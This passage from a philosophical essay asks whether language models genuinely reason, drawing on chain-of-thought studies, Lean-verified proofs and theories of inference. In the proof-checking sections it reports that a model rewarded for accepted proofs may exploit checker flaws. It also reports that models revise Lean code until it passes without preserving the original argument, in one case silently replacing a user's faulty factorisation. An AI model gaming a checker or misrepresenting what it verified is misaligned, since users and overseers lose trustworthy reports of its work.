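The conclusion is more plausible if no swap changes anything the model writes afterward. Readers could still understand the sentence as English, but it would have no role in the model's inferences, so according to conceptual role semantics it would have no content for the model. The models that learned from shuffled mazes come close to this. The checking program parses their traces as statements about particular cells, but those statements are unrelated to the maze the model solves.

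Dots, by contrast, mean nothing to a reader, but the model's internal state at a dot can carry the value 81 in one problem and a different value in the next. The content, if there is any, is in that state rather than in the printed dot.

Replacing a step with a different meaningful step gives better evidence of what the step represents in the model than replacing it with nonsense, which can at best show that the model's answer depends on the step. When Qwen3-4B changes its answer to the one that follows from the new name, we have good reason to say that the old step stood for the old name. Kripke's doubt still applies, but it applies equally to people.

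This evidence concerns names, and much less is known about words such as "if" and "so". *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that keeping only the numbers and symbols in chains of thought had little effect on performance in the tasks it studied, which included multiplication. The written numbers worked like variables in a program. In such chains, "therefore" may not help the model, even if the numbers have definite content.

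A similar test for logical words would need arguments written in sentences. A researcher could let a model derive "The tank drains if the valve is open", hide the premises it came from, and change "if" to "only if". An open valve would then no longer imply that the tank drains. If the model stopped drawing that conclusion, its reasoning would depend on which word was written.

### How people explain their conclusions

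People also make up explanations afterwards. In a study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and almost all of them denied that its position had affected their choice. Similarly, a student who accepts an argument because its conclusion is believable may sincerely say that the conclusion follows from the premises.

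Such mistakes do not show that people never reason. A mathematician may see that a result is true before she finds an argument for it, and she may later misremember how she got there. Similarly, a model may have reasoned even if its chain of thought is unfaithful, but we cannot use that chain as evidence of how it reasoned.

The comparison with the shoppers is less helpful for text that a model uses to reach its answer. The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, but a model writes its chain of thought before the answer and can build on it. A better comparison is someone working through a hard problem on paper. She may give a poor account of how she thought of each line, but if line 12 depends on line 11, a mistake in line 11 will usually affect her result, and we can check that without relying on her account.

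The unreliability of human explanations also weakens Ross's argument that people differ from machines. His argument relies partly on people's certainty that they apply determinate forms of inference. If people can be wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings, their certainty that they followed a particular rule is not strong evidence that they did.

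## What a machine-checked proof settles

If a model writes its argument in a formal language instead of English, a program can check every step, regardless of how the model found the argument. Mathematicians use programs called proof assistants for this, and much recent work with language models relies on one called Lean.

### Modus ponens as a function

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type. Ordinary programming languages also use types, to prevent mistakes such as multiplying a number by a name. The conditional "if p then q" is the type p → q, and its terms are functions that turn any proof of p into a proof of q.

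Suppose h is a proof of "if the valve is open, the tank drains", and hp is a proof of "the valve is open". In Lean's notation, h : p → q and hp : p. Applying the function h to hp gives the term

h hp

which has the type q and is therefore a proof that the tank drains. Modus ponens is just the application of a function. Affirming the consequent would mean applying h to hq, a proof that the tank drains. Lean rejects "h hq" because h takes only proofs of p.

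A small program called the kernel works out the type of a finished term and compares it with the statement. People rarely write long terms by hand. They usually build them with programs called tactics, one of which, for example, solves problems in linear arithmetic. A faulty tactic does not cause a wrong proof to be accepted, because the kernel checks whatever term the tactic built. Users can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, so a proof is complete only if no "sorry" remains.

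### Proposing and rejecting

A model can propose proofs and let Lean reject the invalid ones. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof does this. A 3-billion-parameter network reads the current hypotheses and goals and proposes several tactics. Lean tries each one, and the system discards those that fail and continues searching from the rest. Once the system has a complete proof, a separate run of Lean checks the proof and confirms that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

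The network's mistakes slow the search but do not end up in the proof. If only one in 10,000 proposed proofs is right, the system needs 10,000 attempts on average, but the proof it accepts is as valid as if it had been the first attempt. Voting among copies of a model does not filter out a mistake they share.

This reasoning assumes that the checker never accepts an invalid proof. Suppose that a fraction g of the proposals are valid and that the checker wrongly accepts a fraction ε of the invalid ones. The share of accepted proofs that are invalid is then

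ε(1 − g) / (g + ε(1 − g)).

If the checker never accepts a bad proof, then no accepted proof is bad, however rarely the proposer is right. Suppose instead that the checker accepts one in a million of the bad proofs it sees. If the proposer is right half the time, about one in a million accepted proofs is bad. If the proposer is right once in a million attempts, about half are bad. Training can increase the share of bad proofs, because a network rewarded for accepted proofs may learn to exploit a flaw in the checker. AlphaProof's software temporarily fills unfinished goals using a special axiom, and Hubert and colleagues limited the axiom's visibility to discourage its use elsewhere. The final check on axioms would expose a proof that still relied on it.

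### Results from 2024 to 2026

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, taking two to three days on each. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score. In later tests with its largest computing budget, AlphaProof proved 58.3% of past non-geometry olympiad problems and 56.1% of a set of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two newer systems each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam.

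Proofs in ordinary mathematical English are harder to assess. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledges that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but another it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

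On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI counted Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results and warned that some of the others might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others.

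Outside mathematicians have checked only part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, of which only one had a Lean proof, Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about those without a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes.

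The most thorough independent check so far was of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the 17-million-line Lean proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it a day later after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

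### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

The kernel checks that a term proves a formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 is 0, because subtraction must return a natural number for every pair of inputs. Division by zero also gives 0. Like quus, Lean's subtraction agrees with the ordinary operation in some cases and gives a fixed number in the rest. Someone who overlooked this could state that some natural number n satisfies n − 1 = n, and Lean would accept a proof, because 0 − 1 is 0. The proof would be valid, but it would not prove what most readers would take the statement to mean.

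Such mismatches are common when models translate problems into Lean. Before the 2024 olympiad, DeepMind's translation system produced a correct formal statement for only 60% of 50 olympiad problems, so experts translated the competition problems by hand. Wrong translations did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the mistranslated statements. But they would matter a great deal if someone used a proof of one to claim a solution to the original problem.

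Researchers can partly automate the comparison. Hubert and colleagues used a version of AlphaProof with little computing power to try to prove that a model's translation was equivalent to an expert's. But any two provable statements are equivalent in this sense, even if they mean different things, as "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's last theorem do. Limiting the prover's computing power makes it less likely to establish an equivalence by proving two difficult statements separately. The method still compares one formal statement with another, so a person has to decide whether the expert's version is right.

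People can check that a formal statement matches the original problem without following the whole proof. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well founded. Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said of the 1,147-page written proof, "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They had to understand the formal statement and the definitions it uses, but could leave Lean to check about a million lines of code. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. However, the certificate that Mint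 quotes covers the statement as well as the proof.

### A Lean proof that differs from the written one

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the written argument. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, as a paper with Lean code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's paper and code do not match.

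One lemma in the paper concerns a function F that repeats in two directions and the solution of an equation that sets a certain derivative equal to F. The paper claims that bounds on F's derivatives up to order m + 4 are enough to bound the solution's derivatives up to order m. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs bounds up to order m + 5. For example, let F be a wave with k cycles and a height of 1/k⁴. As k increases, F's first four derivatives stay bounded but the fifth keeps growing. With m = 0, the paper's bound on the solution therefore stays fixed, while the Lean bound grows with k. In a later part of the proof, the Lean code differs from the paper in both the bound and the method of deriving it.

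Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the theorem still holds, but the Lean code does not guarantee that the paper's lemma is true.

A smaller example shows how such a mismatch can hide an error. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it equals −1 and the polynomial equals 1. The model returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. If the user had assumed that Lean had checked his own argument, he would have gone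 on believing the false factorisation.

Bastounis and colleagues trace the problem to the test for success, which is whether Lean accepts the code. A model can revise its code until it passes without preserving the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the model has to find another. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical English is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of deciding for every program whether it ever stops. This rules out a method that works for every text, but a mathematician can still check one lemma.

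### Whether the checker follows a definite rule

Lean's kernel runs on a physical machine, so by Kripke's argument its behaviour fits both Lean's rules and a different set of rules that departs from them only on proofs longer than any the kernel will ever receive.

The rival makes no difference to a proof the machine has checked. Whether "h hp" has the type q depends on Lean's rules, and the machine only needs to have answered correctly in this case. It could do that even if nothing settled what it should do with a proof too long for any computer to store. A checker, like a calculator but unlike a language model, also has designers who wrote down its rules.

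Bugs in the checking programs are a more practical worry. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* argues that the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis could be wrong only if all the programs that checked it have unnoticed bugs. Some of the checkers are written in different languages, so they are unlikely to all have the same bug, but a flaw in their shared logic would affect every one. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. People still have to trust a program or their own reading to check those proofs.

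### What the proof shows about its producer

A valid proof need not come from a valid inference. Suppose a program contains no rules of logic and tries every way of applying h or hp to h or hp. The four candidates are "h h", "h hp", "hp h" and "hp hp". Lean accepts only "h hp" as a proof that the tank drains, so the program finds a correct modus ponens proof within four attempts.

The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, so blind search is hopeless for long proofs. A system that finds them must be able to choose promising steps. AlphaProof's results are evidence that its network does this. Late in training, it solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search, and earlier versions could not match that even with far more steps. Lean checked proofs by the same rules throughout, so the improvement must have come from the network.

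A machine-checked proof does not establish that the network applies rules of inference. The network may have learned which tactics tend to work on similar-looking goals, much as some models add by combining rules of thumb. Lean would keep the resulting mistakes out of the finished proof, so the rejected proposals are better evidence about the network. A researcher could measure how often the network's first proposal is valid, and check whether that rate falls when she changes the subject matter but keeps the logical form.

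Tactics also make it harder to say whether the model or Lean does the inferring. If the model calls Lean's linear arithmetic tactic, it has only chosen the tool, and an ordinary program works out the steps. There is a stronger case that the model and Lean together apply modus ponens than that the model does so alone, since the kernel treats "h hp" the same way whatever p and q are about.

The same gap can exist for people. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". So he cannot have reached the Riemann Hypothesis by following every step from the axioms. But he can make a much shorter valid inference: if Lean accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is true; Lean has accepted a proof of this one; so it is true.

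## What it takes to reason and not merely simulate reasoning

If a language model wrote out Alpöge's short argument about Lean word for word, some philosophers would say that it had drawn the conclusion, and others that it had only simulated a person drawing it.

### Storms, sums and promises

John Searle argued in 1980 that a program simulating a mind would not have one, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Arithmetic seems different, because simulating a calculation can produce the actual answer. If a phone app simulates an old pocket calculator and shows 125 for 68 + 57, its user has the sum and can use it to pay a bill.

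A program that simulates a storm produces only numbers that represent water. But a program that simulates a calculator turns numerals into another numeral, just as the calculator does. Simulating a process therefore seems to duplicate it if all that matters is how the process gets from some symbols to others. The simulation must still repeat the operation, which a film of a calculator doesn't do. The film can show the right digits, but they won't change if someone chooses different numbers to add. Ross thought that machines only simulate addition, so he would deny that even the real calculator adds.

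By contrast, a simulated promise is not a real promise. In a computer simulation of a grain market, one trader may promise another ten tonnes of wheat in the words real traders use, but nobody then owes any wheat, because the simulation contains no person whom others can hold to those words.

If inferring is only getting from some contents to others by a rule, then a system that simulates it closely enough is inferring, just as a system that simulates addition closely enough is adding. Inferring may also require someone who answers for the conclusion, as a promise requires someone who is bound by it, and in that case producing the right steps would not be enough. Searle compares simulated thought to a simulated storm, which leaves no one wet. His comparison fits only if inferring needs something, such as consciousness, that no description of symbols and rules includes.

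Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that simulated reasoning is real reasoning. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that it can be purely behavioural. Reasoning models imitate a person thinking aloud, and can then build on their own output and correct it. Kempt and Lavie therefore want to retire the phrase "stochastic parrots", which critics introduced in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. They don't claim that the models understand what they write. They also consider the stronger view that the written steps express a symbolic process inside the network, but see little reason to believe it yet. They call the models' reasoning brittle because the models lack common sense and contact with the world, but add that most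 people also rely on experience and on rules of thumb whose principles they don't fully understand.

That comparison is fair, but "one's own intellectual capacity" cannot be a purely behavioural condition. Blockhead also solves problems, by looking up answers that someone else worked out, and we can exclude it only by asking how it produces its answers.

Kempt and Lavie also report an argument by Felin and Holweg that models cannot strictly deduce anything because they have no causal expectations about the world. Felin and Holweg conflate learning a premise with deducing what follows from it. A woman needs causal knowledge to find out that open valves drain tanks, but once she has that premise, she can see what follows without that knowledge. She could draw the same kind of conclusion about made-up objects such as blickets.

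### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, holds that inference requires more than the right behaviour. Under his "taking condition", a thinker who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. A woman who infers from two premises that the tank drains regards those premises as support for her conclusion, rather than just having three thoughts in a row. McHugh and Way (2016) reject this condition in *Against the Taking Condition*.

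Boghossian describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content, but he has not inferred the second from the first.

On this account, a person who infers makes the premises her reason for the conclusion. Others can then judge whether her reasons are good and hold her responsible for how she reasoned. Responsibility is a separate requirement from being good or bad, since a person's digestion can also be good or bad, but nobody directly blames her for it. Boghossian excludes machines because people do not hold them responsible for their reasoning, though they may blame a designer, builder or user.

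Everyday inference often seems to fail the condition. Someone who remembers that it rained last night may immediately conclude that the streets are wet, without considering whether the rain supports that conclusion. Boghossian places this inference at level 1.5 on a scale where fully explicit reasoning is 2.0, and he places children's inferences at 1.25. For example, a boy playing hide-and-seek sees a girl's bicycle leaning against a tree and concludes that she must be behind a different tree, although he may be too young to think about whether one thing supports another.

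Boghossian answers that a person can tacitly take her premises to support her conclusion. Someone who has owned a phone for some time can start it up while thinking about other things, but the rules she once learned still guide her, and she tries to recall them when something goes wrong. Similarly, he thinks a person's readiness to put "so" before a conclusion shows that she takes it to have support.

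If a reasoner can tacitly take premises to support a conclusion, a network might do so too. The best candidate so far for such a taking is the direction for validity that Bertolazzi and colleagues found in models' internal states. Those models were judging finished arguments, so a researcher would still need to let a model draw its own conclusion from two premises and then suppress that direction. If the model stopped drawing the conclusion but could still report both premises, something like a taking would have been among the conclusion's causes. One could still object that only a part of the model, and not the model itself, had taken the premises to support the conclusion. That objection would need an account of what counts as the model itself, which is harder to give than the same account for a person.

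### The Tortoise's notebook

The words "because of that" in the taking condition lead to a problem that Lewis Carroll raised in 1895 in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. In a version of his dialogue about the tank, the Tortoise accepts (A) that the tank drains if the valve is open, and (B) that the valve is open, but does not yet accept (Z) that the tank drains. Achilles asks him to grant (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, but still won't accept Z until he has also granted (D) that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Each premise he grants leads to another he must grant first, so he never reaches Z.

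So adding the rule to the premises is not enough to reach a conclusion. Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, responded that learning to infer "is learning to do something". Lean's kernel is a simple example, since it applies the function h to hp without a premise corresponding to C. By contrast, Qwen3-32B had a procedure for addition in its prompt but did not carry it out.

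If taking is a belief that A and B support Z, it seems to closely resemble C. Boghossian distinguishes two possible regresses. The first concerns how a thinker comes to take her premises to support her conclusion. If she has to infer this from a general principle, that inference requires another taking. He replies that she has a vivid intellectual impression, rather than an inferred belief, that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be true too.

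The second regress arises because a reasoner who takes her premises to support a conclusion must still draw that conclusion, and this step also seems to require an inference. Boghossian compares her to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. That intention controls his strokes without his inferring anything as he plays.

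McHugh and Way had already considered the view that takings are intuitions. They allow that an intuition may need no further justification, but find it unclear how an intuition could lead anyone to draw a conclusion without becoming another premise. They also doubt that children and animals have the concept of support. The tennis player example does show how a general, conditional state can guide someone directly, but it may also undermine Boghossian's case for takings. If an intention of the form "if left, then backhand" can work without a further inference, then perhaps a belief of the form "if the valve is open, the tank drains" can too, in which case the taking is unnecessary.

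Other philosophers also reject the condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that appealing to processes below the level of the person does not stop the regress as long as the taking condition holds, and recommends dropping it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily think they gain by inference.

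Ulf Hlobil suggests a different test in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014). He thinks an account of inference should explain why it is absurd to say "The valve is open, so the tank drains, but the one doesn't support the other". McHugh and Way explain this without assuming that a reasoner must take her premises to support her conclusion. They argue that anyone who reasons this way is making a serious mistake by her own standards. One could test a model for the same fault by checking whether it draws conclusions that it elsewhere classifies as unsupported by the same premises. People would sometimes fail this test too, because they forget what they argued earlier.

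### The right causes

A causal account doesn't require the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. It requires only that accepting the premises cause the thinker to accept the conclusion in the right way. The words "in the right way" are essential. Suppose a woman reads the two premises about the valve, gets bored, goes to make coffee and sees through a window that the tank is draining. Reading the premises caused her belief, but she formed it by seeing the tank and not by inference.

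Hilary Kornblith counts a transition between representations as reasoning if the representations interact on the basis of their content. His example, which Boghossian discusses, is the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. It stops doing this for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. A frog, by contrast, keeps swallowing birdshot pellets as if they were flies. Boghossian objects that the depressive's thoughts also interact on the basis of their content.

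One can exclude the depressive without bringing back the taking condition. His habit connects fun with suffering and would not help him reason about valves or blickets, whereas a person who applies modus ponens does the same thing whatever the premises are about. McHugh and Way mention several other ways to exclude the depressive, such as requiring that the thinker follow a rule or have an aim in reasoning.

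In a model, the premises always cause the conclusion in some sense, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens. The earlier experiments that altered an intermediate step, either inside the network or in the written text, are better evidence of reasoning, because the models often switched to the conclusion that followed from the altered step. These experiments don't yet show that a model would treat every conditional alike.

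A causal condition on reasoning doesn't depend on what people are aware of, so they can meet it in fast, unreflective inference. They can also fail it without noticing, as they probably do when belief bias leads them to accept an invalid syllogism.

### The right role

Functional accounts specify in more detail how a mental transition must work to count as reasoning. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who call the basic unit of reasoning a "bare inferential transition". Such a transition works the same way whatever its content. Its inputs must have parts arranged as in a sentence, and it must follow a logical rule that serves to preserve truth. The reasoner need not be aware of it, so the account suits quick human inferences well. Buckner has defended a weaker requirement that also covers animals. On his view, reasoning can use mental maps, similarities,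 and rules of thumb that work well enough in the animal's surroundings.

A network would meet the stricter requirement if its internal state for "if the valve is open, the tank drains" had a separate part for each clause, and if the same mechanism, for any two clauses, matched the first part to the second premise and passed on the other part. The closest evidence that Millière and Buckner discuss comes from a transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on simple programs that assign variables to other variables. Given a = 7, b = a and c = b, for example, the network must return 7 for c. Early in training it used shallow rules of thumb, but it later developed a mechanism that traces the chain back step by step, whatever the letters and values are.

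Millière and Buckner leave open whether this is a bare inferential transition in the full sense, because the network's states may not have the structure of sentences and its procedure may be less robust than a built-in rule. They also warn that models trained on ordinary text are a more complicated case. Overall, they consider the argument that models reason to be weak if reasoning requires a person's attitudes and endorsement, but increasingly suggestive if it requires only the right transitions between structured representations.

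In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) reach a more negative answer. They focus mainly on abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a likely cause. "The tank is draining, so the valve is probably open" can be a sensible abduction, but presenting it as a deduction would be affirming the consequent. They imagine a user who asks why her car won't start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery, considers thick oil and settles on the battery. In their view, the model has produced the sort of text that people write when they weigh two hypotheses, without weighing them itself.

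They reply to several objections. They say a model that outperforms people on a reasoning test may have been trained on many similar problems and may fail when the format changes. This reply is now somewhat weaker for simple deductions, because rewording syllogisms hardly changed the best models' verdicts. They answer the suggestion that reasoning models are different by saying that these models still produce their hidden chain of thought token by token.

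Floridi and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that a model without tools cannot check its explanations. A mechanic can test the battery, but the model cannot examine the car. This matters for abduction, whose conclusions go beyond the evidence, but an inference by modus ponens leaves nothing further to test. Their broader claim that models follow no rules of logic relies mostly on the training objective and on how models choose words. Neither rules out a learned mechanism for conditionals, and Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explored aspects of the models such as attention.

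### Beliefs and suppositions

Most accounts of inference start from beliefs, so it matters whether models have any. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) find strong evidence on one part of the question, that models have internal states that represent the world. One of their examples is a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A classifier could tell from the model's internal states whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner add that when researchers altered the state for one square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. Later work suggests, however, that the model relied on many local rules of thumb rather than a single consistent picture of the game.

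Goldstein and Levinstein hold that to have beliefs and desires, a model must have stable dispositions to act as well as a representation of the board. They find models' behaviour in games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence of such dispositions. Cappelen and Dever, whose work Millière and Buckner survey, argue that models have beliefs because people correctly describe them as answering questions, and nothing can answer a question without having beliefs.

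Detecting a particular belief is harder. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann tested classifiers meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true, and that the classifiers did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training. A classifier that seemed to detect a model's belief that the valve is open might therefore give the wrong result for "The valve is not open".

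Reasoning can also start from suppositions, as Boghossian himself allows. A logic student can work out what would follow if all toasters were made of gold, and a user who gives a model two premises about a tank rarely cares whether it believes them. The model only has to treat them as given while it works out the consequences. The best models' scores on syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions suggest that they can do this. So models may be able to reason from suppositions even if they have no beliefs, unless supposing something also requires a mind that has beliefs.

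### Answering for a conclusion

The philosopher Robert Brandom starts from how people treat one another's claims when they reason. On his account, a woman who asserts that the valve is open commits herself to that claim. Other people may ask for her reasons, and they may use what she said as a premise. If she then concludes that the tank drains, she commits herself to that too, and she is entitled to it if the inference is good and she was entitled to the premises. If someone shows her that the valve is stuck shut, she has to defend what she said or take it back. A parrot that squawks "The tank drains" whenever it hears running water does not make any such commitment.

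McHugh and Way accept a much weaker claim of this kind. On their view, someone who infers is committed to the claim that her premises support her conclusion, in the sense that she can defend her inference only if they do. She need not have thought about support at all, so fast inferences meet this condition as easily as slow ones, and even children can meet it. Boghossian notes that adults tell children not to jump to conclusions, which treats children as answerable for how they reason.

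A model can do some of this in conversation. It can give reasons when a user asks for them and withdraw a conclusion when she withdraws a premise. To test how well it keeps track of what its conclusions depend on, she could let it conclude from an open valve that the tank drains and that the pump therefore stops, then tell it that the valve was shut all along. It should recognize that it no longer has grounds for either conclusion. GPT-5.1 rarely revised its conclusions in the test of defeasible reasoning, so it might do badly here too.

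Even a model that kept perfect track of commitments might not have undertaken any. When OpenAI's unreleased model wrote faulty proofs, the company, not the model, withdrew the manuscripts. If developers gave a system a lasting record of its claims and made it correct them, people might come to treat the claims as the system's own. The same network could then count as reasoning in one institution but not in another. That sounds odd if reasoning is a process inside the network, but less odd if reasoning is partly a social status, just as a piece of paper can be money in one country and not in another.

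Boghossian discusses Mark Richard's proposal to make responsibility depend less on how a person reaches a conclusion. A man notices that the light won't go on and finds himself believing that he pulled out a wire when he changed the bulb. The process was automatic, but he can still keep or reject the belief, so others can hold him responsible for it. Boghossian compares him to a quality control executive who didn't make a defective product but let it through. Boghossian objects that the man can review the belief only by reasoning explicitly, so not all reasoning can be automatic. A system that drafts an answer and then reviews it has a similar structure, and Boghossian's objection would apply to the reviewing stage.

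### Whether "genuine" adds anything

Suppose we knew every answer a model would give to arguments about valves and blickets, and understood the mechanism that produced those answers. Learning that the model genuinely reasoned would not help us predict anything more. Wein made a similar complaint about the claim that people "really" square numbers.

Those who defend the distinction between reasoning and simulating reasoning say it concerns entitlement and responsibility, not prediction. Floridi and colleagues suggest that when a model and a person reach the same hypothesis by different processes, the difference may not matter for the content of the hypothesis but may matter for its justification.

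The appeal to entitlement settles little by itself. An engineer who relies on a model's conclusion needs to know how reliable the model is in cases like hers, and she can learn that from its behaviour and mechanism. If she follows the argument and sees that it is valid, she only needs to check that the premises are true. Whether the model itself has good reasons for its conclusion depends on what counts as a good reason and on whether the model reached the conclusion from the premises in the right way, which is again a question about mechanism.

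If "genuine" reasoning means reasoning that someone is responsible for, then the word is informative about the people using a network, not about how well the network reasons. For example, two copies of one network could run in two control rooms and give identical answers, with an engineer signing every conclusion in the first room and nobody signing them in the second. The rooms differ in who answers for a mistake, but neither copy reasons better than the other.

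Boghossian connects responsibility with control, so he would not accept that it is only an arrangement among people. In his view, a person is responsible for an inference because she could have reasoned differently if she had thought it desirable. Whether a model has that kind of control is partly an empirical question. Kempt and Lavie point out that reasoning models can correct themselves partway through a problem. But Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes check an earlier step correctly and then ignore the result, which is poor evidence of control.

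If a model wrongly tells an operator that a tank is draining and the basement floods, investigators will look for the fault in the model and ask the operator why she relied on it. If a colleague had made the same mistake, they would also ask him why he hadn't checked. They could ask the model the same question, and it would print a reply, but it is unclear what would make that reply an excuse or an admission.
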